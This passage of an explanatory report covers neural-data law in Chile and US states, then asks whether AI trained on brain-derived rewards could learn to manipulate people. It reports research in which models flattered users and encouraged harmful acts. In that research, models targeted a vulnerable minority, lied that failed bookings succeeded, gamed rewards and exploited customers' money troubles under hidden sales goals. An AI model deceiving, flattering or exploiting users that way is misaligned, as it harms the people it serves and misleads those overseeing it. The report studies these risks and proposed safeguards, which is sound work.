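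Girardi's case is good evidence for these critics' view. The court took its rule on consent from a 2006 statute that was not written for consumer headsets, and one of the two rights it found violated was the ordinary right to privacy. Under older laws, the court could probably have issued the same order to delete his data.

de Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, asks why neural data needs special protection at all, and whether it can be traced to an individual in the way DNA can. Picking one person out of a large population by their EEG is still impractical, but an employer who already knows whose recording it is could search it for signs of illness.

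The right to free will is the most open to the objection that these rights are vague. Philosophers disagree about what free will is, so a judge would struggle to decide whether a headset or chatbot had violated it. Fair access to mental augmentation is also hard to enforce as an individual right, because it depends on public spending and on how a country distributes new technology. Mental privacy is much clearer, although someone still has to decide which inferences from brain data it covers.

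Supporters reply that general rights are not enough for devices that read brain activity directly. Yuste argues in La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología* (2026) that a specific legal framework is indispensable. Stanford Law School defends Chile's amendment more narrowly, arguing that it gives information derived from brain activity a constitutional status that ordinary data protection law does not. The Supreme Court called the amendment a direct mandate of protection and cited it before concluding that new neurotechnology needs special scrutiny.

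This narrower argument is more convincing, particularly since the new data law does not name neural data. A Chilean who objects to a decoded score can at least cite a passage in the constitution that seems to cover it. But the passage does not specify what companies may do with the score, and only Congress or a series of further cases can settle that.

### Elsewhere in Latin America

Other governments in the region have taken up the idea, mostly through proposals and non-binding principles. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added neurorights to its constitution in December 2023. Legislators in Brazil's congress have proposed protecting mental integrity in the federal constitution and adding neural data to the country's data protection law. Legislators in Mexico and Argentina have also introduced bills. In 2023 the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of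 American States, adopted principles on neurotechnology and human rights to guide governments in drafting laws.

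## What do Colorado and other US states require of companies that hold neural data?

At least six states have passed laws on neural data since 2024, and most of these laws require a company to get a person's consent before using the data. Those in Delaware and Vermont have yet to take effect. The laws leave large gaps. Colorado's may not cover a recording that a company uses only to infer whether a person approves of something, and it mostly excludes people who wear a headset for work. Montana's may apply only to companies that handle genetic data.

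### Colorado's two definitions

Colorado acted first, in April 2024. Only three members of its House voted against the bill and nobody in the Senate did, according to Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) adds two definitions to the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general law on personal data:

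- **Neural data** is information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, provided that a device can process it or help to process it.
- **Biological data** is data that comes from using technology to process, measure or analyse a person's body or its properties, including neural ones, if someone uses the data or intends to use it for identification. The definition ends with a separate sentence stating that biological data includes neural data.

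The Colorado Privacy Act already listed types of sensitive data, which companies must handle more carefully than other personal data. The 2024 bill added biological data to that list but did not list neural data separately.

Lawmakers wrote in the bill's opening findings that collecting neural data always involves involuntary disclosure, and that people who agree to a narrow use are unlikely to know how much they are sharing. This fairly describes an annotator whose error-related potentials (ErrPs) go straight to a decoder.

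### What companies must do with sensitive data

The *Colorado Privacy Act* (2021) requires a company to get opt-in consent before it processes sensitive data. Consent must be a clear action showing the person's free, specific and informed agreement. Accepting broad terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matters does not count, and neither does agreement obtained through a manipulative interface.

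The company must also write a data protection assessment, which weighs the benefits of using the data against the risks to the people it describes. For all personal data, companies must explain what they do with it, collect no more than they need and keep it secure. People can see, correct and delete their personal data, and opt out of its sale.

These duties apply to companies that do business in Colorado or aim their products at its residents, if they handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year. The threshold is 25,000 for companies that make money from selling personal data. State and local governments, state universities and employment records are exempt, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB21-190* (2021).

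The attorney general and district attorneys enforce the act. Individuals cannot sue under it, so a Coloradan could not use it to bring a case like the one Girardi brought against Emotiv in Chile.

### Does the company have to be identifying people?

Colorado's privacy act treats neural data as sensitive only as a kind of biological data, and data counts as biological only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. A company training a reward model uses neural data to learn whether a person liked an answer, and it usually already knows who the person is. Under a literal reading, this data is not sensitive, so the company does not need the consent that the act requires for sensitive data.

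In *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, Victory (2025) reads the clause this way and doubts that it covers many consumer uses, if any, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. The clause would cover a company that used EEG to check that the right annotator was wearing the headset. A company whose software could identify someone from a recording would not be covered unless it used the data that way or intended to.

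There is a good argument for reading the law more broadly, as covering all neural data, whatever the company does with it. The definition of biological data already includes neural properties and activities, subject to the identification condition, so the extra sentence at the end would add almost nothing if the same condition applied to it. The bill's declaration also lists biological data and neural data as separate additions to the sensitive category, and attaches the condition only to biological data. Lawmakers were worried that neural data can reveal emotions and mental states, which has little to do with identification.

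On the other hand, the legislature could easily have listed neural data separately, but it did not. Courts usually give a law's operative text more weight than its declaration. The wider reading seems closer to what lawmakers meant, but a company could defend the narrower one. Asking for consent takes little effort, so a careful company would do it anyway.

### A worked case: paying people to wear EEG headsets

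Suppose a company pays 300 Colorado residents to wear EEG headsets at home while its chatbot answers their questions, and then trains a reward model on the recordings.

Colorado's law applies only to companies above a certain size. The threshold counts everyone whose personal data a company handles, not just the people wearing headsets, so a developer with 100,000 chatbot users in Colorado meets it, but a start-up with no customers and 300 paid volunteers does not.

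The act defines a consumer as a Colorado resident acting only in an individual or household context, and excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. If the company hires the 300 people as annotators, the act's rules on neural data probably do not protect them. Someone who answers an advertisement and gets $50 for an evening is harder to classify, because selling a recording of your brain activity might count as acting in a commercial context.

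The recordings are personal data if the company can reasonably link them to the people whose brain activity they record. Removing names would not be enough to take them outside the act. The company would also have to take reasonable steps to keep anyone from linking the data to a person, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and contractually require recipients to do the same. Preventing re-identification would be difficult with only 300 people to match the recordings against.

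The Colorado Privacy Act exempts state universities, such as the University of Colorado, and research that follows the federal rules protecting human subjects. A company developing a product often works outside those rules. It might instead rely on an exception that allows internal research to develop or improve products. But if that exception removed the need for consent, almost any AI developer could ignore the rules on sensitive data, so a regulator would probably resist such a broad reading.

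**Does the company need opt-in consent?** If the earlier questions haven't ruled the company out, the answer depends on how the identification clause is read. The company needs consent and a data protection assessment on the wider reading, but neither for the EEG itself on the narrower one. Even then, it would need consent if the recordings revealed something else on the sensitive list, such as a health condition.

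### Colorado's biometric law may apply instead

The start-up could also come under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), which took effect in July 2025 and applies to companies of any size. The law regulates biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and other unique biological patterns. Data can qualify if someone could process it to identify a person uniquely, even if nobody does.

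EEG recordings might well qualify, since software has matched them to people in small groups. A company could reply that such matching is still impractical in a large population.

If EEG does qualify, the company must tell each person why it is collecting the recordings and how long it will keep them. It cannot sell the recordings, and it must delete them once they have served their original purpose or 24 months after its last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

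The law also allows a company to buy a person's biometric identifiers only if it pays that person, gets their consent, and keeps the purchase separate from providing them with a product or service. A cash payment for an evening's recording might meet these conditions, but a free chatbot subscription in return for EEG data probably would not. The rule refers to the person being paid as a consumer, which suggests that payment does not by itself remove the law's protection.

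The biometric law also protects workers better than the rules on neural data do, and it counts contractors as employees. An employer can make consent a condition of the job only for certain purposes, such as security and recording working hours, and training a reward model is not one of them. But the law also allows uses that an employee would reasonably expect from their job description. A company could advertise for "EEG annotators" and argue that anyone who took the job expected to wear a headset.

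### How California, Montana and Connecticut differ

The next three states also amended existing privacy laws, but they wrote different definitions.

| | California (SB 1223) | Montana (SB 163) | Connecticut (SB 1295) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Nerves covered | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central only |
| Inferred data | Excludes data inferred from nonneural information | Excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation | No explicit exclusion |
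| Consent | Not required, but people can limit use | Express consent | Opt-in consent |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. All three definitions cover EEG. A wristband that reads the nerve signals going to the hand would be covered in California and Montana but probably not in Connecticut.

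The exclusions for inferred data matter because several experiments combine brain recordings with other signals. Shih and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated car partly on pupil size. In Montana, the EEG from such an experiment would count as neural data, but the pupil measurements would not. Victory objects that an emotion inferred from someone's heart rate, breathing and speech can be just as revealing as one read from their nervous system.

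A company could argue that the same exclusions in Montana's law apply to fNIRS and fMRI data, because both methods measure changes in blood oxygen, which are a physical effect of neural activity. The wording allows this reading, though it would be an odd result because the law also covers information that brain-recording devices capture.

California's stricter rules apply only when a company uses neural data to infer characteristics about a person. A decoder that estimates whether someone likes an answer arguably does that, so California's condition fits brain-derived rewards better than Colorado's. But California gives people a weaker right. They can tell a business to use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide what they asked for, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026), and the business can begin using it before they object.

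Montana's legislature added brain data to a genetic privacy law, but the law's duties apply only to organisations that offer genetic tests or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. Read literally, the law places no duties on a headset company that handles no genetic data. Victory suggests that lawmakers may have accidentally kept the old definition of which organisations are covered.

Connecticut's law covers the widest range of companies, because it applies to any business that handles sensitive data, however small. The start-up's size would not exempt it if its 300 volunteers lived in Connecticut.

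### The laws enacted in 2026

One of the two laws Vermont passed, *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but imposes no duties on companies. The bill as introduced would have banned devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. According to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), legislators removed this ban and the bill's other enforceable rules before passing it. A state advisory council must recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027.

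Vermont's other law, S.71, is a general privacy act that takes effect in January 2028. The only neural data it covers is data from the central nervous system, and it applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers a year. A company must have consent to use the data, and the use must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the company collected it.

Cooley gives the example of an app that uses brain data to help people concentrate. Training an AI model on that data to improve the app might be reasonably necessary, though Cooley considers the question open. Training another company's model on it would be much harder to justify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) lists an exception for using data internally to improve products, which would strengthen the app maker's case.

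The company in the worked case would pass this test easily, because it collects EEG specifically to train a reward model. Passing would be harder for a headband maker that sold its product for sleep or meditation and then used the recordings to build a general brain model. The maker could try to avoid the problem by listing AI training among its purposes from the start. Cooley advises companies considering this to consult a lawyer.

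Delaware's governor signed HB 380 on 2 September, and it takes effect in January 2027. It adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data, along with inferences that reveal anything on the list. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes a requirement like Vermont's, under which companies need consent and must limit themselves to what is necessary and proportionate for the purposes they disclosed. A company can sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product the person asked for, and only with clear notice and consent.

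California's new law, AB 1883, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer a worker's emotional state or collect neural data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September as part of a package on AI at work, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). It allows workplace surveillance tools for safety and sets a penalty for each violation, as the trade publication HR Dive reported when the bill passed. Some employers are exempt, including those in industries subject to federal law or contracts, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026).

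The law could stop a California company from putting EEG headsets on its own annotators, even if they agree. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the law defines surveillance tools broadly, including devices that collect data about employees by means other than watching them in person. A headset would still collect the worker's neural data even if the company used it to evaluate the chatbot and not the worker.

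Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma also passed general privacy laws in the first half of 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). None of them was among the five states that Cooley counted in June as having neural-data laws, before Delaware became the sixth.

### Federal powers and the MIND Act

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that these can include how companies collect, use and share neural data. The FTC would have a clear case against a headband maker that promised to use recordings only to track sleep and then trained an AI model on them. The FTC's rule on reporting breaches of health data probably also applies to neural data.

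But the FTC has to prove unfairness or deception case by case, and it cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. A company that disclosed a broad use of brain data in its privacy policy would be harder to accuse of deception than one that disclosed nothing.

The MIND Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the FTC to study how the government should protect neural data. It would not itself give people a right to refuse the use of their neural data to train AI. The bill was still awaiting action in April 2026, according to Machine Herald's *Neural Data Privacy Bills Sweep Across US States* (2026), an article written by an AI model.

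Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws by preventing states from going further than the federal rules. The privacy group EPIC makes this objection in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026).

It is unclear whether any US regulator has brought an enforcement action over neural data. The reviews by Victory, Cooley and the Future of Privacy Forum mention none, but they mainly cover what the laws require. Regulators have had little time to use the newer laws. Connecticut's rules had been in force for only five months by December 2026, and Vermont's attorney general cannot enforce S.71 until 2028. Until mid-2029, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action.

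## Could a system rewarded by brain responses learn to manipulate people?

A system rewarded by brain responses could probably learn to manipulate people if the brain signal were good enough to train on, but no experiment has shown this. The concern comes from how reward training works and from language models, some of which learned to flatter or deceive when developers trained them on thumbs-up ratings, emoji and simulated approval. Systems steered by brain signals have so far produced faces that volunteers found attractive and pictures that resembled a target.

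Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. A system can manipulate people without intending anything if training has made outputs that influence them this way more common.

### The incentive

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for raising a signal in its users' EEG. Training then favors outputs that raise the signal, whatever the reason. A clear explanation might raise it, but so might a compliment, an alarming claim or a story that breaks off before the end. The reward is a number from a decoder, so it doesn't show which of these caused the rise. If compliments raise the number more than explanations do, and the reward doesn't otherwise penalize compliments, the chatbot will learn to give more of them.

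This argument requires that the signal can increase without serving the person's interests, which happens easily. Activity in the brain's reward regions may reflect wanting something more than liking it, and attention is an even weaker sign of benefit. In *Preference vs. Performance* (2026), a classifier used students' EEG to recognise teaching in their preferred style with over 83% accuracy, but their preferences did not determine how much they learned. The paper nevertheless proposes systems that change a lesson whenever EEG engagement drops, to hold attention "regardless of the pedagogical strategy". A tutoring system trained on that signal alone would be rewarded as much for entertaining a pupil as for teaching fractions.

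### How selection exploits error

Choosing outputs by a noisy score favours those with lucky errors. Suppose each output has some true value to the person, and the measurement adds an error. The two are independent, follow a bell curve around zero and each have a variance of 1. The measured score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the winning score:

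2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55

Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, or about 1.8 units. A developer who trusted the score would think the output was twice as good as it is.

The person still gets a much better output than average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs would raise the value further, to about 2.7 units, with an equal amount of error in the score. Random error therefore makes training less efficient, but doesn't make it favor outputs that are worse for the person.

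Manipulation is worse than random noise because the system can learn to produce the error. A burst of electrical noise that inflates one reading won't return when the chatbot repeats the answer, but a compliment can inflate the reading every time. Suppose a compliment adds 2 units of error to the score and takes 1 unit off the answer's value, perhaps because it replaces a useful criticism. The measured score still rises by 1, so training reinforces the compliment. Once the chatbot has learned to include a compliment in every answer, each answer is worth 1 unit less to the person.

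A system could also get more reward by changing how a person responds later. For example, if a chatbot makes someone anxious, that person may react more strongly to its reassurance the next day. Training can reinforce this strategy even if the system doesn't plan it, but only if the algorithm rewards early messages for responses that come much later, or if the developer keeps retraining the system on people it has already changed.

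Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when selection makes an unwanted behaviour more common. They were interested in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. If a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the behaviour becomes more common by:

N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

Here behaviour is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour in question and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. With N = 100, U^(N−1) is 0.37 for an answer at the 99th percentile but only 0.00003 for one at the 90th, so the result depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers. If flattery is especially common among them, selection will make it more frequent, even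 if flattering answers score badly on average.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies received a higher average reward. Picking the highest-reward answer out of N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So stronger optimisation can also make a model more truthful, if the reward favours corrections. Nobody has measured whether a reward based on brain responses would favour agreement or correction.

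### Models trained on ordinary user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-tuned model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

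The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background details and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they tested no real people. Their experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify and target a vulnerable minority of users, if such a minority exists and its feedback rewards harm. It doesn't estimate how many real users would reward harmful behaviour.

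Milder effects have occurred with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later, because the model had started validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a trial had liked the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

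Meta ran a more controlled test with a reward model that predicted whether a user would add a heart emoji to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight their training gave to this prediction. In live use, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye more often, with the share of messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%.

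A system that exploits its reward by saying goodbye too often is harmless, but one that flatters people can do more damage. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people, comparing chatbots that endorsed people's behaviour in personal conflicts with ones that did not. When people discussed a conflict from their own lives, the sycophantic chatbot left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more, so a system trained on their ratings would probably become more sycophantic.

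In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences. In the social media simulation, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with a 188.6% rise in disinformation, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

### Evidence against a simple story

More recent work suggests that preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Just before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were just after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

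This fits with Shapira and colleagues' results. If a reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the overall effect can be small or be in either direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, often when agreement was appropriate. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared chatbots and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

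However, the models that Yang and colleagues tested learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, not from the ongoing reactions of their own users. A system could learn from brain responses in either way. Yang and colleagues' results are the better guide if developers collect EEG once from paid raters, while the experience of OpenAI and Meta is more relevant if a product keeps learning from the people who use it.

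Models can also exploit vulnerable people without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 models played customer-service assistants, some with a hidden sales goal. An airline customer with very little money asked one model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

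Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training causes this behaviour. But it suggests that models can already exploit people, so a brain-derived reward would only have to make them do it more often.

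### Images generated from a person's own EEG

The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* describes the closest direct evidence, a 2021 experiment by Michiel Spapé and colleagues. A generative network produced hundreds of artificial faces. The researchers asked 30 volunteers wearing EEG electrodes to look at the faces one at a time and pay attention to those they found attractive. Software learned each person's brain response to the attractive faces and combined those faces' features to generate new ones. The volunteers then judged the new faces alongside matched controls in a double-blind test, and the new faces matched their preferences more than 80% of the time.

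This shows that EEG can be used to tailor an image to one person's taste, including taste the person might find hard to describe. But the volunteers cooperated by concentrating on attractive faces, and clicking on those faces would have given the software similar information. The system also didn't keep adjusting the faces to get ever stronger responses, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so would lead to manipulation.

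Newer work has a tighter feedback loop. In one experiment with *MindPilot*, ten people memorised a target picture and then viewed generated images while their EEG guided the next round. Over ten rounds, the participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The researchers excluded four people from the analysis linking EEG scores to ratings because of poor recordings, and their records don't give a numerical threshold for exclusion.

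A separate experiment tried to make images more pleasant, using participants' ratings as feedback rather than EEG. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy. Participants rated how each image made them feel, which is different from a lasting change in mood.

The researchers warn that different images can evoke similar EEG responses. A system trained to produce a particular brain response could therefore do so with an unintended image, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because doing so earned heart reactions.

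### What brain signals would add to clicks and ratings

Brain signals could provide far more feedback. Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand, but a headset could produce a reading for every message, or even every sentence. Even a poor decoder might be useful. If it is right 60% of the time and its errors are random, 25 readings are worth roughly one error-free reading, so a thousand messages would supply the equivalent of about 40 error-free readings.

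Users would also have less control over what they reward, because they can withhold a thumbs-up but not a brain response.

Brain signals might also reveal whom to target and when. In the 2024 simulations, the model relied on background details, and Jiang and colleagues' customers stated their problems outright. A good enough decoder could detect anxiety or tiredness the user never mentioned. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for modelling individuals but warns that a model of someone's emotional vulnerabilities could be used to manipulate them and gradually shift what they want. Current decoders work poorly on new people, so this is a future risk, mainly for products people wear long enough to calibrate.

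*Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes a planned study of a language model that responds to live EEG and eye tracking. The researchers will evaluate the model partly by an EEG measure of engagement. They will also measure task accuracy where possible, which matters because a chatbot could hold people's attention without helping them.

### Reasons to expect less manipulation

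With today's decoders, EEG may be too noisy for a system to learn much from it, including how to manipulate people. But noise also slows down the learning of helpful behaviour. The strongest effects are the easiest to learn from a noisy signal. Gallitto and colleagues' program, for example, reliably found the best contrast for a checkerboard but not the best flicker speed. If alarm produces a bigger EEG response than a good explanation, a system could learn to alarm people before it learns to explain things well.

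Brain signals could also expose flattery. For *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues gave volunteers in an fMRI experiment either honest feedback or unconditional praise after a visual task. The right nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, responded more strongly to sincere praise. A reward based on this difference might favour honest answers even when people rate flattering ones highly.

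People can react favourably to flattery they know is false. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied customers who could tell that a compliment was insincere. According to a summary from HKUST (2010), their university in Hong Kong, the customers corrected their conscious opinion of the flatterer, but an unconscious positive effect remained. The American Marketing Association adds that this unconscious attitude had more influence on what followed than the corrected one. An involuntary brain signal might pick up the reaction that people were trying to correct, and training would then reward flattery they knew was false.

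Error-related potentials (ErrPs) seem better suited, because they could penalise a flattering answer that the reader recognises as wrong. But they wouldn't penalise a mistake the reader doesn't notice, so a system could also avoid penalties by hiding its mistakes. The simulated booking assistant did this when it lied about a failure that the user couldn't see.

A fixed reward model is a more dependable protection. If researchers record people's responses once and then train the system against a fixed model that predicts them, as in the driving study by Zhuang and colleagues, the system can't raise its reward by changing those people. It can still exploit flaws in the model's predictions, and what it learns may affect people outside the original group. If a developer later updates the reward model with new users' responses, the system could then raise its reward by changing those users.

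### Safeguards

The most natural safeguard is to require a person's considered approval alongside the brain signal. Approval needs its own minimum score, because if the two scores are only added, a strong brain response can make up for weak approval. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.9 on the brain signal and 0.4 on approval, and an honest one scores 0.5 and 0.7. The flattering answer has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2. If the developer first rejects every answer with approval below 0.6, only the honest one remains. Han and colleagues suggest something similar for Meta's chatbot, treating helpfulness as a constraint the model must satisfy instead of another term in a sum.

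However, people need to have thought their approval through. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot highly straight after using it, so asking whether an answer was good may not catch flattery. Asking about flattery directly seems to work better. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. Subtle flattery would be harder to spot, but a questionnaire is much cheaper than a brain scan. Developers could also ask people a week later whether the advice had helped.

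After its 2025 update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for quick flattery, but training directly on long-term satisfaction gives a system more incentive to change what satisfies people. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. It may be safer to use delayed approval to reject bad answers than to maximise it.

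Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the system might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. It also does not reduce existing sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues found a lot of it before preference training.

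Filtering out bad examples has had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of their trips instead. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either, because the therapy chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

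A simple precaution is to give the system as little information as possible about the people whose responses it learns from. Williams and colleagues consider paid annotators safer than users because a model with no information about an individual annotator can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. For brain data, this means pooling many people's responses and not giving the chatbot a live signal or a profile of the person using it. Companies would then lose the personalisation that makes headsets attractive to them.

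Tests for manipulation should measure its effects on people as well as the tactics a model uses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did both, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Testers also need to examine more than the average effect. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot harms half of them, the overall rate of harm rises by only one percentage point, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

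## Can predicted brain responses be used to influence people who were never recorded?

Researchers can use predicted brain responses to change brain activity in new people. They have fitted encoding models to a few volunteers' scans, used the models to choose sentences or images, and shown these to other people to raise or lower activity in targeted brain areas. Nobody has shown that this changes what anyone believes, buys or does. In a test on YouTube videos, predicted responses did not track which moments viewers rewatched.

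The possibility matters because the audience never has to be recorded. Once a few volunteers have agreed to be scanned, a company could use a model trained on their brain responses to score adverts or chatbot replies meant for millions of people who know nothing about it.

### Using a prediction as a target

To use an encoding model as a target, software predicts the response to each candidate stimulus, keeps the candidates with the highest predictions, edits or recombines them, and scores the new versions. If S(x) is the predicted response to stimulus x, averaged over the target brain region, the search looks for:

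best stimulus = the x with the highest S(x)

The simplest search only ranks existing sentences or photographs. A more advanced one generates new material and improves it over many rounds. If the whole model is differentiable, the software can also calculate how to change each part of an image to raise the predicted brain response, then make thousands of small changes. Training the simulated car on predicted EEG used the same principle, but it changed the car's driving instead of an image.

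This loop does not compare the predicted responses with real brain activity. As with any learned reward, a strong enough search will find stimuli that the model scores too highly, so researchers have to test the highest-scoring stimuli on people.

### Meta's TRIBE v2

In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and speech. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Three existing AI models turn the video frames, the soundtrack and the transcript into lists of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines these over 100-second windows and predicts activity once a second at 20,484 points on the cortex.

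Meta's TRIBE v2 model learned from only 25 volunteers, who spent about 450 hours in scanners between them. The researchers tested it on another 695, recorded for about an hour each on average. Together, the two groups make up the dataset of more than 700 people mentioned in Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), which the paper counts as 720.

TRIBE v2 predicts the average brain response of a group of people who were not in its training data. Its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response on the cleanest test dataset, in which 176 people watched film clips. That leaves about 84% of the variation unexplained, but it is twice the median participant's own correlation with the group average, because a single scan is so noisy. A company may therefore learn more about how a typical brain responds to a film by running TRIBE v2 than by scanning one person.

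The model predicts a particular person's responses better after fine-tuning on up to an hour of that person's scans. Without those scans, it gives the same predictions for every unrecorded person, which limits its use for exploiting individual weaknesses.

The paper also covers eight regions below the cortex, including the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. Predictions for these regions were two to three times less accurate than for the cortex. One of the eight regions, the lateral ventricles, consists of fluid-filled spaces without neurons, yet text and audio predicted parts of it well. Some of the predictable signal there probably comes from blood vessels, movement or neighbouring tissue.

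d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The volunteers lay still and watched or listened, so the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't predict what people do.

### Tests in real brains

The method first worked in monkeys. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a neural network to design images that would strongly activate chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system. The images produced about 40% more activity than natural ones, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. Electrodes in the monkeys' brains let the researchers target small groups of neurons, which is impossible with a scanner.

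In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) built encoding models from eight people's fMRI responses to thousands of photographs, then scanned six new people. They chose some photographs for the highest predicted response in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and written words, and others for an average response. They also generated artificial images for the same two levels of predicted response.

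The high-prediction images produced significantly stronger responses in all three target areas. Generated images and chosen photographs did equally well in the face and body areas, but the photographs did better in the word area.

People's responses to the same images also differed a lot, with correlations between pairs of new participants ranging from 0 to 0.35. Gu and colleagues then fitted a model to each person and generated images for that person's face area. These images produced a stronger response than images made for other participants, but the difference was not statistically significant in the target area.

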